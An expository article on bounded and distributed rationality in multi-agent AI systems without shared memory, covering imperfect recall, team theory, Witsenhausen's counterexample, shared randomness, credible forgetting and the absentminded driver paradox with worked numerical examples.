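# Bounded and distributed rationality in multi-agent AI systems without shared memory

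## The standard rational agent and what changes when it is distributed

Bounded rationality is the study of choice under limits on memory, information and computing power. Distributed rationality concerns systems in which each part acts on its own observations and no part knows everything that the parts know together. Both start from the rational agent of economics and decision theory, a single decision maker that forms beliefs about the world, values the possible results of its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected value.

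Many AI systems do not have this form. A company may run hundreds of copies of one language model at once, each in a session that starts with no record of the others. Each machine, copy or session that observes and acts on its own is a node of the larger system. Whether the nodes together amount to one rational agent or many depends largely on what they share. Game theorists worked out much of the relevant mathematics in the 1950s.

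### The standard model

A decision problem has actions that the agent can take, states of the world that it cannot control, and an outcome for every pairing of an action with a state. The agent holds a probability P(s) for each state s and a utility for each outcome, which is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action a is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

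EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s

The rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Economists usually defend this rule with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Suppose an AI system looks after a company's software, which has broken down. The fault is in the database with probability 0.6 and in the network with probability 0.4. Restoring everything from a backup has a utility of 7 whatever the cause. A targeted repair has a utility of 10 if it addresses the faulty part and 0 if it does not. Repairing the database then has an expected utility of 6 and repairing the network 4, so restoring from the backup is the best choice.

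Evidence alters the probabilities through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the agent has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an error message appears in 90% of database faults and 30% of network faults. Once the agent sees the message, its probability for a database fault rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82. Repairing the database is now worth about 8.2, so the agent no longer chooses the backup.

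### Decisions in sequence

When an agent acts more than once, game theorists draw the problem as a tree. The tree branches wherever chance or the agent moves, and every path ends in a payoff. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) sets out the version for a single decision maker. It groups the points at which the agent acts into information sets. The agent knows which information set it has reached but cannot tell apart the points inside it. A strategy assigns an action to each information set, so the agent cannot plan different actions for points it cannot tell apart.

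Suppose the repair system now works in two steps. In step 1 it learns the cause of the fault from the logs, then either restores the backup for a payoff of 7 or leaves the fault for step 2. In step 2 it repairs either the database or the network. A system that remembers the logs leaves every fault for step 2, makes the right repair and gets a payoff of 10.

Suppose instead that the contents of the logs are no longer available in step 2. The point after a database fault and the point after a network fault then belong to a single information set, so the strategy must specify the same repair for both. This leaves eight strategies. Two of them send one kind of fault forward and then repair the other part. The table below shows the outcomes of the remaining six, with the two that always restore sharing a row.

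| If step 1 finds a database fault | If step 1 finds a network fault | Step 2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Restore backup | Repair database | 8.8 |
| Restore backup | Leave it | Repair network | 8.2 |
| Restore backup | Restore backup | (never reached) | 7.0 |
| Leave it | Leave it | Repair database | 6.0 |
| Leave it | Leave it | Repair network | 4.0 |

Losing this information lowers the payoff by only 1.2 units, because the best strategy recovers part of the information by convention. Under that strategy, only database faults reach step 2, so reaching it reveals the cause. Piccione and Rubinstein require the agent's beliefs to match its strategy in this way. The agent must weight each point in an information set by how often the strategy leads there, which in this tree gives the same beliefs as Bayes' rule. A system that leaves every fault for step 2 should assign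 probability 0.6 to a database fault when it gets there, and a system that follows the best strategy should assign probability 1, although the world is the same in both cases.

### Four assumptions

The payoff of 10 for the system with a memory depends on four assumptions. First, a single decision maker's beliefs and utilities govern both steps. Second, the decision maker has perfect recall. Third, comparing all its strategies takes no time or computation. The comparison is easy with eight strategies but infeasible in a large tree, since thirty information sets with two actions each already give more than a billion strategies. Fourth, its preferences are the same at both steps. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) notes that economists usually take preferences as given from outside the theory.

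Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in the early 1950s. In his 1953 wording, the rules allow each player "to remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". Piccione and Rubinstein test for it by listing, for each point at which the agent acts, the information sets it has passed through and the actions it took there, in order. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set were reached by the same sequence. The forgetful repair system fails this test because one of its two histories contains a database fault and the other a network fault. Absentmindedness is a more severe failure, in which a single path through the tree crosses the same information set twice and the agent cannot tell whether it has already been there, like a driver who does not know which motorway exit is coming up.

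Battigalli and Generoso (2021) point out in *Information Flows and Memory in Games* that Kuhn's wording is flawed, because the rules of a game can determine what a player learns but hardly what a player remembers. They therefore describe the two separately. Amateurs at a chessboard see every move but must remember the earlier ones, while an online platform shows players the whole record. Battigalli and Generoso prove that any pattern of information sets, including absentminded ones, can result from some combination of incoming messages and memory abilities, and that different combinations can produce the same pattern. The tree for the repair system is therefore the same whether someone deleted the log readings or nobody ever passed them on. The best strategy is also the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to an engineer, because adding storage fixes the first fault and sending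 a message fixes the second.

Imperfect recall can also model limits on computation. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that a driver who remembers every junction perfectly may still fail to work out that the current one is the seventeenth. That failure puts two decision points in the same information set, just as forgetting would. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) also describe imperfect recall as a common model of bounded rationality.

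Perfect recall also matters when an agent randomises its choices. The agent can draw a complete plan at random before anything happens (a mixed strategy), or make a separate random draw at every information set (a behaviour strategy). Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, give the modern statement of Kuhn's theorem, which says that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same distribution of outcomes, whatever the other players do. Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, proved that this equivalence holds in general only if recall is perfect.

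*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of forgetting with a penalty kick. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and chooses again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If she draws a whole plan at random, left twice or right twice with equal chances, she is unpredictable and her two choices always match. With a separate coin toss for each choice, they differ half the time. If the shooter must randomise separately at each decision, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating alone.

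### Why a distributed system resembles a forgetful agent

Now suppose the two steps of the repair job run on different nodes. Node 1 reads the logs, and node 2 has to act before it receives what node 1 found. Neither node has lost any memory, but the system as a whole knew the cause of the fault at node 1 and doesn't know it at node 2. Tewolde and colleagues describe a highly distributed agent as having in effect forgotten what it knew, because it acts at a second node without having learned what happened at the first. The tree, the table of strategies and the best payoff of 8.8 stay the same.

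The idea is almost as old as the formal theory. Thompson suggested in 1952 that a "player" might be a team whose members cannot agree on a common strategy between plays or communicate adequately during a play. John Isbell gave this interpretation its usual form in 1957. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Isbell's decision maker is an organisation of many agents with the same interests who act at different times. Its strategy is the full set of instructions the agents receive. The organisation may be forgetful because its agents cannot communicate well or because it has to keep the instructions simple.

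In bridge, for example, two partners share a payoff but hold different cards and may not talk freely. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) treats each partnership as one player with imperfect recall, as if a single person looked at North's hand, made a bid, and forgot the hand before looking at South's. *Distributed Games* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999) applies a similar idea to players who act through agents at several locations, and adds that such players can decide strategically how much to recall.

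The resemblance holds only for nodes that share a payoff and received their strategy from a common source. If the two repair nodes must each work out a policy alone, node 1 may follow the convention worth 8.8 while node 2 follows the one worth 8.2. Node 1 then leaves only database faults, node 2 repairs the network every time, and the pair earns 2.8, far below the 7 that the backup guarantees.

Real systems also have partial remedies. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device for keeping track of lost information, but nodes can often write to a file or send a message with some overhead. A designer can even install the same random number in two nodes before they separate, so that they can carry out a jointly drawn plan like the shooter's without communicating. Tewolde and colleagues set such coordination aside because it would amount to a form of memory. The forgetful agent is a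 worst case for a system whose nodes can exchange messages reliably and with little overhead.

### Three cases that share a tree

Trees with the same information sets can describe quite different systems. In one case the nodes are different agents with a common aim, like bridge partners or models from several companies working on one task. These agents may reason differently, so each can infer little about the others' decisions from its own.

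Copies of one program are a different case because they respond similarly to similar inputs. Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars of the same make meeting on the road. Each car does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Because they run the same algorithm, each car can be sure that the other will make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a reason to drive defensively. The cars also represent different owners, so they can have different payoffs even though they run the same code. Copies can also act at different times. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI agent that developers test in simulation and that must later act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the test.

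Finally, a single agent may lose its memory between sessions. Conitzer's example is a driving assistant that takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Careless drivers get into these situations more often than careful ones, so the number of past interventions would be evidence about the driver, but the assistant has no access to it. Deciding what the assistant should believe about the driver is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe on waking with no memory of earlier awakenings. Deployed systems can combine the cases, as when copies of one model take different roles and each starts every session without memory of the last.

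### Preferences, beliefs and boundaries as design choices

Theorists have to accept human forgetfulness as a fact, but Conitzer's proposal starts from the observation that designers can choose how much an AI system forgets. They can build anything from a system that forgets everything immediately to one whose nodes instantly share all data about all users. They must also decide what the system pursues, how it forms beliefs, and where one agent ends and the next begins.

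Agent boundaries are the least familiar item on that list. If all cars of one make have their software updated together, partly using data those cars recorded, a single car hardly contains an AI agent of its own. Its owner may still expect it to put her safety first and keep her location private, and Conitzer warns that disappointing such expectations could slow the adoption of a safer technology. The boundary can also depend on the purpose. Cars could pool all their data and still decide selfishly, or decide altruistically and share little.

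Forgetting is useful partly because a system that serves many users and recalls everything raises concerns about privacy, security and loyalty. A node that knows all users' affairs may not act in the best interest of the one it is serving. Conitzer suggests that two nodes with no shared information, or one node whose memory the operator erases when a new user arrives, may count as several agents. Forgetting also helps systems scale. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker dropped unimportant details of the past so that they could model the present in more detail.

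Conitzer argues that an agent's beliefs need designing too, because theorists still dispute which probabilities a forgetful agent should hold even when everyone agrees on how the world works. A designer could avoid the dispute by comparing whole policies and installing the best, as in the table above. Conitzer grants that whoever writes the algorithm can commit its nodes in advance and might as well do so. But he resists giving up beliefs altogether, because in complicated environments it helps enormously to work out what is likely separately from what to do about it. His paper is a research agenda and does not prove which design is best. He expects progress to come from restricted theories for particular settings, such as security.

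### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a given system meets them. Thought experiments test a rule of belief or choice on a case simple enough for everyone to see what the rule recommends, but if people dispute that recommendation, no further measurement can settle the matter. Numerical tests give the size of an effect, such as the 1.2 units that the repair system loses, but the size depends on the payoffs chosen. In controlled experiments with teams of language models, the experimenter decides what each node sees and can therefore trace a failure to its cause, at least for the models and tasks tested. Observations of deployed systems capture real workloads and mistakes, but usually lack a second run in which only one thing differs. Piccione and Rubinstein set an empirical standard for their own subject when they wrote that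 the ultimate proof that imperfect recall matters in economics could only come from a model that clearly explains an economic phenomenon, and they did not claim to have one.

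## Proofs about joint choice with separate information

The repair system has only eight strategies, so its designer can find the best one by writing out a table. Team theory covers the general case. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it from the 1950s onwards to study organisations whose members want the same thing but know different things. Its central question is whether the members can reach the best joint plan by each improving only their own part.

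### The team problem

A team has n members with a common prior, meaning that all of them start from the same probabilities. Chance picks a state of the world s. Member i sees an observation yᵢ, which depends on s, and takes an action aᵢ. A rule γᵢ gives member i an action for every observation it might make. The team picks all the rules together, before anyone observes anything, so as to maximise a single expected payoff:

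E[u(γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ), s)]

Each observation a member might make is an information set, and the full list of rules is the team's strategy. The rules depend on one another, because member 1's best action after seeing y₁ depends on what member 2 would do after each observation member 2 might have made.

*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) defines two standards for such rules. A set of rules is globally optimal if no other set does better. It is person-by-person optimal if no member can do better by changing only its own rule. Game theorists would call a person-by-person optimal set a Nash equilibrium of a game in which everyone has the same payoff.

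Every globally optimal set of rules is person-by-person optimal, but the reverse is not always true, even in tiny problems. Suppose a team of two nodes gets a payoff of 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. When both choose A, the payoff falls from 1 to 0 if only one node switches to B. Choosing A is therefore rational for each node given the other's choice, even though the team gets half the payoff it could have.

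Small steps do not help either. If node 1 chooses B with probability p and node 2 with probability q, the expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2pq. Every gradual route from "both A" to "both B" passes through a point where this payoff is 2/3 or less, so the nodes can avoid the drop only by switching together in a single step.

In the repair system, too, neither node alone can improve on the convention worth 8.2, although another convention is worth 8.8. A single forgetful agent can get stuck in the same way. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) describes a player who takes the best action at each information set separately and earns 2, although the best overall plan would earn almost 2.5.

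### When local improvement is enough

In 1962 Radner proved that, for a large class of teams, any person-by-person optimal set of rules is globally optimal. The team must be static, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes. The payoff must be differentiable and concave in all the actions jointly, and some technical conditions must also hold. (A payoff is concave if a blend of two joint actions always yields at least the same blend of their two payoffs.) If the payoff is strictly concave, only one set of rules is person-by-person optimal.

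Suppose a better set of rules exists. Because the payoff is concave, even a small step from the current rules towards the better ones raises it. Because the payoff is differentiable, the effect of a small joint step is approximately the sum of the effects of each member's part. If the sum is positive, at least one part has a positive effect, so at least one member could have raised the payoff by changing only its own rules.

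The A/B problem violates concavity, since its payoff is linear in each node's probability but dips along the path where both change together. Differentiability matters as well. Suppose two nodes each set a working speed between 0 and 1, and the job runs at the slower speed. This payoff is concave but has a kink where the speeds are equal. Setting both speeds to 0 is person-by-person optimal, because neither node can speed up the job alone.

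Engineers use the theorem most often in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, where all random quantities have normal distributions, observations are linear in them, and the cost is quadratic. Radner showed that the best rules for a static team of this kind are linear in the observations.

For example, suppose two nodes must together offset an unexpected surge in workload x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Node i reads yᵢ, which equals x plus independent noise of variance 1. The team pays (x − a₁ − a₂)² for the part of the surge it fails to offset and a₁² + a₂² for the effort. Given node 2's rule, the best action for node 1 satisfies

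2a₁ = E[x | y₁] − E[a₂ | y₁]

The expected surge given y₁ is y₁/2. If node 2 uses the rule a₂ = c·y₂, then the expected value of a₂ given y₁ is c·y₁/2. Using the same rule for both nodes gives 2c = 1/2 − c/2, so c = 1/5. Each node therefore offsets a fifth of its own reading, and by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules, linear or not, does better. The expected cost is 0.60, compared with about 0.56 if both nodes saw both readings and 1 if neither acted.

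Many systems are not static, because one node changes something that another node later observes. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) credits Ho and Chu with extending the linear result to non-static systems with "partially nested" information. This means that whenever one node's action affects another's observation, the node acting later also knows everything the earlier one knew. Nodes satisfy this condition if they pass on their full logs along with their work.

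### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control engineers once conjectured that linear rules are best in every problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) pointed out that existing proofs covered only a single controller with perfect memory, and refuted the conjecture with a two-stage problem.

1. Controller 1 observes the starting state x₀ exactly. This is a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 adds a correction u₁, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁, and the team pays k²u₁².
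2. Controller 2 observes y = x₁ + v, where v is noise with variance 1. It picks a number u₂, and the team pays (x₁ − u₂)².

Controller 1 has perfect information but incurs a penalty for acting. Controller 2 incurs no penalty for acting, but it receives only a noisy observation of the state and does not know x₀, which Controller 1 knew. If Controller 2 also knew x₀, the problem would be trivial, because Controller 1 could do nothing, Controller 2 could set u₂ = x₀, and the total penalty would be zero. As in the repair system, a single controller without memory of its earlier observation would face the same problem as two controllers that cannot communicate.

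In the standard case, k = 0.2 and σ = 5. A linear rule for Controller 1 multiplies the state by a constant. By Witsenhausen's formulas, two constants tie for the lowest linear cost, 0.96. One leaves the state almost unchanged, and Controller 2 then makes an estimation error with a variance of nearly 1. The other shrinks the state almost to zero, so Controller 1 bears the cost of nearly the whole correction and Controller 2 has little left to do.

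Witsenhausen's alternative is for Controller 1 to move every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5. Controller 2 then needs only the sign of x₁, and at that distance from zero, noise with variance 1 flips the sign less than once in three million times. The correction therefore both changes the state and encodes a message in it. A linear rule cannot do this because it leaves no gaps between the possible values of x₁, so the noise makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart.

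*Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) lists the costs of the nonlinear rules in the table below. The costs in the two linear rows follow from Witsenhausen's formulas.

| Rule for Controller 1 | Cost of stage 1 | Cost of stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the state by 0.958 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Multiply the state by 0.042 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.9600 |
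| Move the state to +5 or −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Move the state to +3.99 or −3.99 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Staircase with slightly sloped steps | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

The levels at ±3.99 do better than those at ±5 because 3.99 is the average distance of x₀ from zero, so the corrections are smaller. A staircase with more levels makes them smaller still, but Controller 2 then makes a few more mistakes.

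Both of the best linear designs are person-by-person optimal. If Controller 1 uses a linear rule, the state and the observation are jointly Gaussian, so the best estimate of the state is linear in the observation. If Controller 2 uses a linear rule, Controller 1 minimizes a quadratic cost, and its best rule is linear. Witsenhausen concluded that a design that is best among linear designs is also best among all designs in which at least one rule is linear. Signalling helps only if both controllers change together, one to send and the other to decode. Radner's theorem does not apply, because Controller 1's action affects what Controller 2 sees, and Witsenhausen notes that the cost is not convex in Controller 1's rule.

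These traps also affect the search for good rules. Kron and colleagues fix one controller's rule, optimise the other's, and then swap. Each optimisation lowers the cost, but the procedure can stop at rules that are only locally optimal. They therefore begin with k = 3, where the best correction is almost zero, and lower k in stages to 0.2, starting each search from the previous solution. The steps of the staircase appear when k reaches about 0.4 to 0.6. Their total cost of 0.16692462 was the lowest reported by 2012. It is only an upper bound on the minimum cost, since a numerical search of this kind cannot rule out a better design.

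Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue from earlier results that the main difficulty remains even when nodes have a separate channel for messages, which is arguably the usual case in practice. They also replace the Gaussian noise with bounded noise and with disturbances that an adversary chooses. In both versions, rules that move the state to a set of discrete levels can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

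The advantage depends on the parameters. In a preprint from October 2026, Lu and Li prove exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive k. If σ = 5, they are optimal only when k is at least about 1.98, so the standard case lies well inside the nonlinear region. As a check, Lu and Li searched numerically at 192 pairs of parameters and found 39 improvements on the best linear rule, all on the predicted side of the boundary. They also prove that in the nonlinear region no formula from a very broad class can describe an optimal rule for Controller 1 exactly, though a simple approximation can still come very close.

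### A coordinator that sees only shared information

Witsenhausen's two controllers share no observations, but most distributed systems share some information, such as a common log or a status message that every node receives. In 2013, Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis showed how to use this shared information to turn a team problem into a problem for a single decision maker. Their common-information method has five steps.

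1. Divide what each node knows into a shared part, which all nodes have and keep, and a private part.
2. Imagine a coordinator that sees only the shared part. Since it cannot see any node's private information, it does not choose actions. It gives each node a prescription, which is a rule such as "restart if your private reading is above 10, otherwise wait".
3. Each node applies its prescription to its private information and acts. The results may add something to the shared part.
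4. The coordinator updates its probabilities for the state of the world and for every node's private information. It can use Bayes' rule for this because it knows which prescriptions it issued.
5. Working backwards from the last step, find the best prescriptions for each set of probabilities that the coordinator might hold.

The coordinator has perfect recall because shared information only accumulates, so the standard methods for a single decision maker with incomplete information apply to it. Its calculations use only information that every node has. Each node can therefore do them itself and then follow its own prescription, so the system does not need an actual coordinator.

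In the repair system, only node 1 knows the cause of the fault, but both nodes learn whether node 1 left the fault for step 2. At the start, the coordinator has four possible prescriptions for node 1, one for each way of assigning "leave" or "restore" to the two kinds of fault. For each prescription, it computes the probability of each kind of fault given that node 1 left it, then picks the best repair for those probabilities. It therefore finds the convention worth 8.8 without comparing all eight complete strategies. This saves little work here but can save a great deal over many steps, because the coordinator's probabilities replace the whole shared history.

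The method helps less when nodes share little information. In Witsenhausen's problem, the coordinator would have to choose Controller 1's entire rule at the outset, which is as hard as the original problem. The number of possible prescriptions also grows quickly with the amount of private information. A node with two actions and ten possible private readings has 1,024 possible prescriptions, and two such nodes have more than a million possible pairs of prescriptions. Even finite team problems can be computationally hard.

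The nodes must also resolve ties in the same way. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, illustrate this with a game that begins with a random move, left or right with equal probability. The agent sees the move and can stop for a payoff of 2. If it continues, it forgets the move and has to guess it, earning 3 if correct and losing 6 if wrong. One convention is to continue only after "left" and then guess left. Another is to continue only after "right" and then guess right. Each earns 2.5 on average, but an agent that follows one convention when deciding whether to continue and the other when guessing averages −2. Halpern and Pass remark that an agent that cannot remember its own strategy might prudently stop every time.

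This problem does not arise with perfect recall, because the agent can recompute an optimal strategy at every decision and choose any of the tied actions. Distributed nodes that recompute the plan separately need a fixed tie-breaking rule or a copy of the plan.

### Private coins and a shared seed

Nodes that share a seed, a random number they all received in advance, can achieve things that they cannot with private randomisation. We can measure the difference in the penalty kick with the forgetful shooter, who scores if her two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way.

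Count a goal as 1 and anything else as 0. Let the shooter choose left with probability a at her first decision and b at her second, with separate coin tosses, and let the goalkeeper jump left with probability c. The chance of a goal is then

ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − b)c

No set of probabilities is stable. If the goalkeeper always jumps to one side, the shooter will always shoot to the other, and then the goalkeeper should change sides. If the goalkeeper randomises, he must be indifferent between his two jumps, which requires a + b = 1. The chance of a goal is then ab, which is at most 1/4. But against any goalkeeper, the shooter can score with probability at least 1/2 by choosing the side he covers less often both times. She would therefore abandon any plan with a + b = 1, so Tewolde and colleagues find no Nash equilibrium in this game.

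With a shared seed, the shooter draws "left twice" or "right twice" with equal chances and scores half the time wherever the goalkeeper jumps. With separate tosses she can guarantee at most 1/4, so in this game the seed doubles her guaranteed payoff and restores the equilibrium. This works only if the goalkeeper cannot read the seed, since otherwise he would save every shot.

A shared random seed cannot raise the expected payoff of a team with no opponent. Choosing a plan at random gives an expected payoff equal to a weighted average of the plans' payoffs, which cannot exceed the payoff of the best plan. Separate coin tosses do not help either, unless an agent is absentminded.

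Suppose two copies of one program have to take different tasks, but they see identical inputs and have no labels to tell them apart. Any fixed rule sends both to the same task, and so does a rule that depends only on a shared seed. If each tosses its own coin, they take different tasks half the time. A shared seed helps copies match their choices, and adding distinct labels also lets them choose differently.

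A forgetful player may need to draw a plan at random before the game and randomise again at each decision within that plan. Halpern and Pass therefore allow strategies that do both, and they trace such strategies to Isbell.

### When more memory cannot hurt

A lone decision maker never does worse with more memory, provided the memory is free and the decision maker chooses its plan optimally. Čermák and colleagues prove the main step, which is that if a forgetful player's information sets are split just enough to restore perfect recall, every deterministic plan the player had before is still available. The player can follow any of those plans by ignoring what it remembers, so its best plan with full memory is at least as good.

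Full memory raises the best payoff from 2.5 to 3 in the left-or-right game and from 8.8 to 10 in the repair system, and it lowers the cost to zero in Witsenhausen's problem. The same argument covers a whole team, as long as the team can choose all its rules again after a node gains information. It does not cover a node that starts to use new information while the other nodes follow their old rules, because that node may break a convention they depend on.

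### When credible forgetting can help

The argument also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response to what the decision maker remembers, but customers and rivals often do. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study an imaginary pill that makes a player forget chosen information. Other players can see the player take it.

One of their examples is a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day, and the most he would pay for it is the same on both days. The shopkeeper knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she remembers the first day, a purchase tells her that the customer values the item highly, and she will raise the price. The customer anticipates this and hesitates to buy. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun describe, she charges 0.3 on the first day. She then charges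 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he did not. He buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. Her average revenue comes from two groups of customers:

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

If the seller is certain to forget, customers have no reason to avoid buying on the first day. She charges 0.5 on both days, and half of all customers buy twice, so she earns an average of 0.5 per customer.

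Forgetting works here as a substitute for a promise not to raise the price, but it leaves the customer worse off. His average gain, which is what the items are worth to him minus what he pays, falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and this loss is larger than the shopkeeper's gain.

The customer also has to believe that she will forget. If he believes it and she secretly keeps a record, she can offer a price of 0.25 on the second day to those who refused to pay 0.5. This raises her average revenue to 0.5625, so she has a motive to cheat. Software makes cheating easy because an operator can keep a hidden copy of any data. Schlegel and Sun propose to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read and that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They acknowledge that researchers have broken such protections by measuring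 side effects like the timing of memory access.

Credible forgetting could also make information easier to sell. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a buyer could inspect the information and then verifiably forget it if no sale follows. With language models, a separate instance could inspect the information and be deleted afterwards.

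In other cases forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a criminal gang that extorts a different business each day and punishes anyone who offers too little, to frighten later victims. A single owner who forgets the gang's past gains nothing, since the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees them do it, the gang can no longer make money from a reputation for violence. In the resulting equilibrium, every owner offers a small amount and the gang accepts it. The models show that such outcomes are possible among players who reason strategically and know each other's options, but not how real buyers, sellers or software agents respond to a promise to forget.

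## Thought experiments about belief and choice after forgetting

Team theory compares whole plans before the task begins. A node may also reconsider its plan partway through, without knowing everything that came before. With perfect recall this is harmless, because a plan that was optimal at the start remains optimal at every point it leads to. After forgetting, a node can come to prefer an action that the best plan rules out. Whether it does depends on how it estimates where it is in the task and how much it assumes its present choice determines. Philosophers and game theorists have debated both questions using a few short thought experiments.

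### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who sits in a bar late at night and plans his trip home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two junctions look the same, and at the second he will not remember passing the first, so both belong to one information set.

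If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising at each junction. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical counterpart, in which a content recommender runs on many phones that have no contact with the operator during the day. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the operator learns little, so each phone should randomise.

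Now suppose the driver has settled on p = 2/3 and arrives at a junction. Over many trips he would reach the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. The first junction therefore accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, of his arrivals. If he takes this as his probability of being there and looks for the best p from now on, he maximises

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The first bracket is his expected payoff with both junctions ahead of him, and the second is his expected payoff with only one left. By this calculation, his expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan, so he wants to exit twice as often as he had planned. Yet a driver who uses 1/3 on every trip earns an average of only 1. Nothing has happened to justify the change, since his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach a junction.

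The calculation assumes that the new p governs this junction and any later one, while the old p governed any earlier one. But if this reasoning moves him at the second junction, it should already have moved him at the first. Suppose instead that he treats his choice at the other junction as fixed, so that he continues there with probability 2/3 whatever he does here. His two actions are then worth

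Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

When the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. No other probability has this property. A driver who continues more often is more likely to be at the second junction already and should exit, while one who continues less often should drive on.

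Piccione and Rubinstein call this the modified multiself approach. It treats the driver at each junction as a separate self who controls only the present action. A strategy is a multiself equilibrium if no self gains by being the only one to depart from it. They prove that every ex ante optimal strategy is a multiself equilibrium.

In the bar, the driver would regard 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip, but at a junction he would refuse it because he now expects 1.6. The first number is an average over trips, and the second is an average over arrivals at junctions. Trips with a positive payoff reach two junctions, while a trip that ends at the first exit reaches only one, so the average over arrivals counts the profitable trips twice.

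### What a forgetful agent can control

The journal that published the driver story in 1997 also printed several replies. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the multiself approach is the only correct one, because a driver at one junction cannot act at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this assumption is plausible but not the only reasonable one. They asked why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he will soon face identical circumstances.

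They also described a case in which the driver does control the later junction. At each junction he runs a program that computes the rational strategy. He can accept its output or replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability at every junction he reaches. If the program tells him to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes he accepted that output at any earlier junction, replacing it with 1/3 looks better, for the reasons above. The only output he would never want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19 per trip. A node that can overwrite its own later instructions therefore faces a different problem from one that can only act, and may do worse if it overwrites them.

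Itzhak Gilboa proposed replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to meet the first junction. This game has a symmetric equilibrium at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that it also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The pair then gets 4 if the continuing agent comes first and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. The driver cannot use this plan because nothing distinguishes his two selves. Two nodes with distinct labels could use it, even if neither knew which of them came first.

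Similar disputes arise without absentmindedness. In the repair system, the best convention has node 1 restore the backup after a network fault, for a payoff of 7. If node 1 could leave the fault and also change node 2's repair, the payoff would be 10. By Piccione and Rubinstein's standard, the agent would want to abandon its best plan halfway. Battigalli (1997) objects in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* that node 2 would never learn of the change. It would see nothing unusual, conclude that the database was at fault and follow the original plan.

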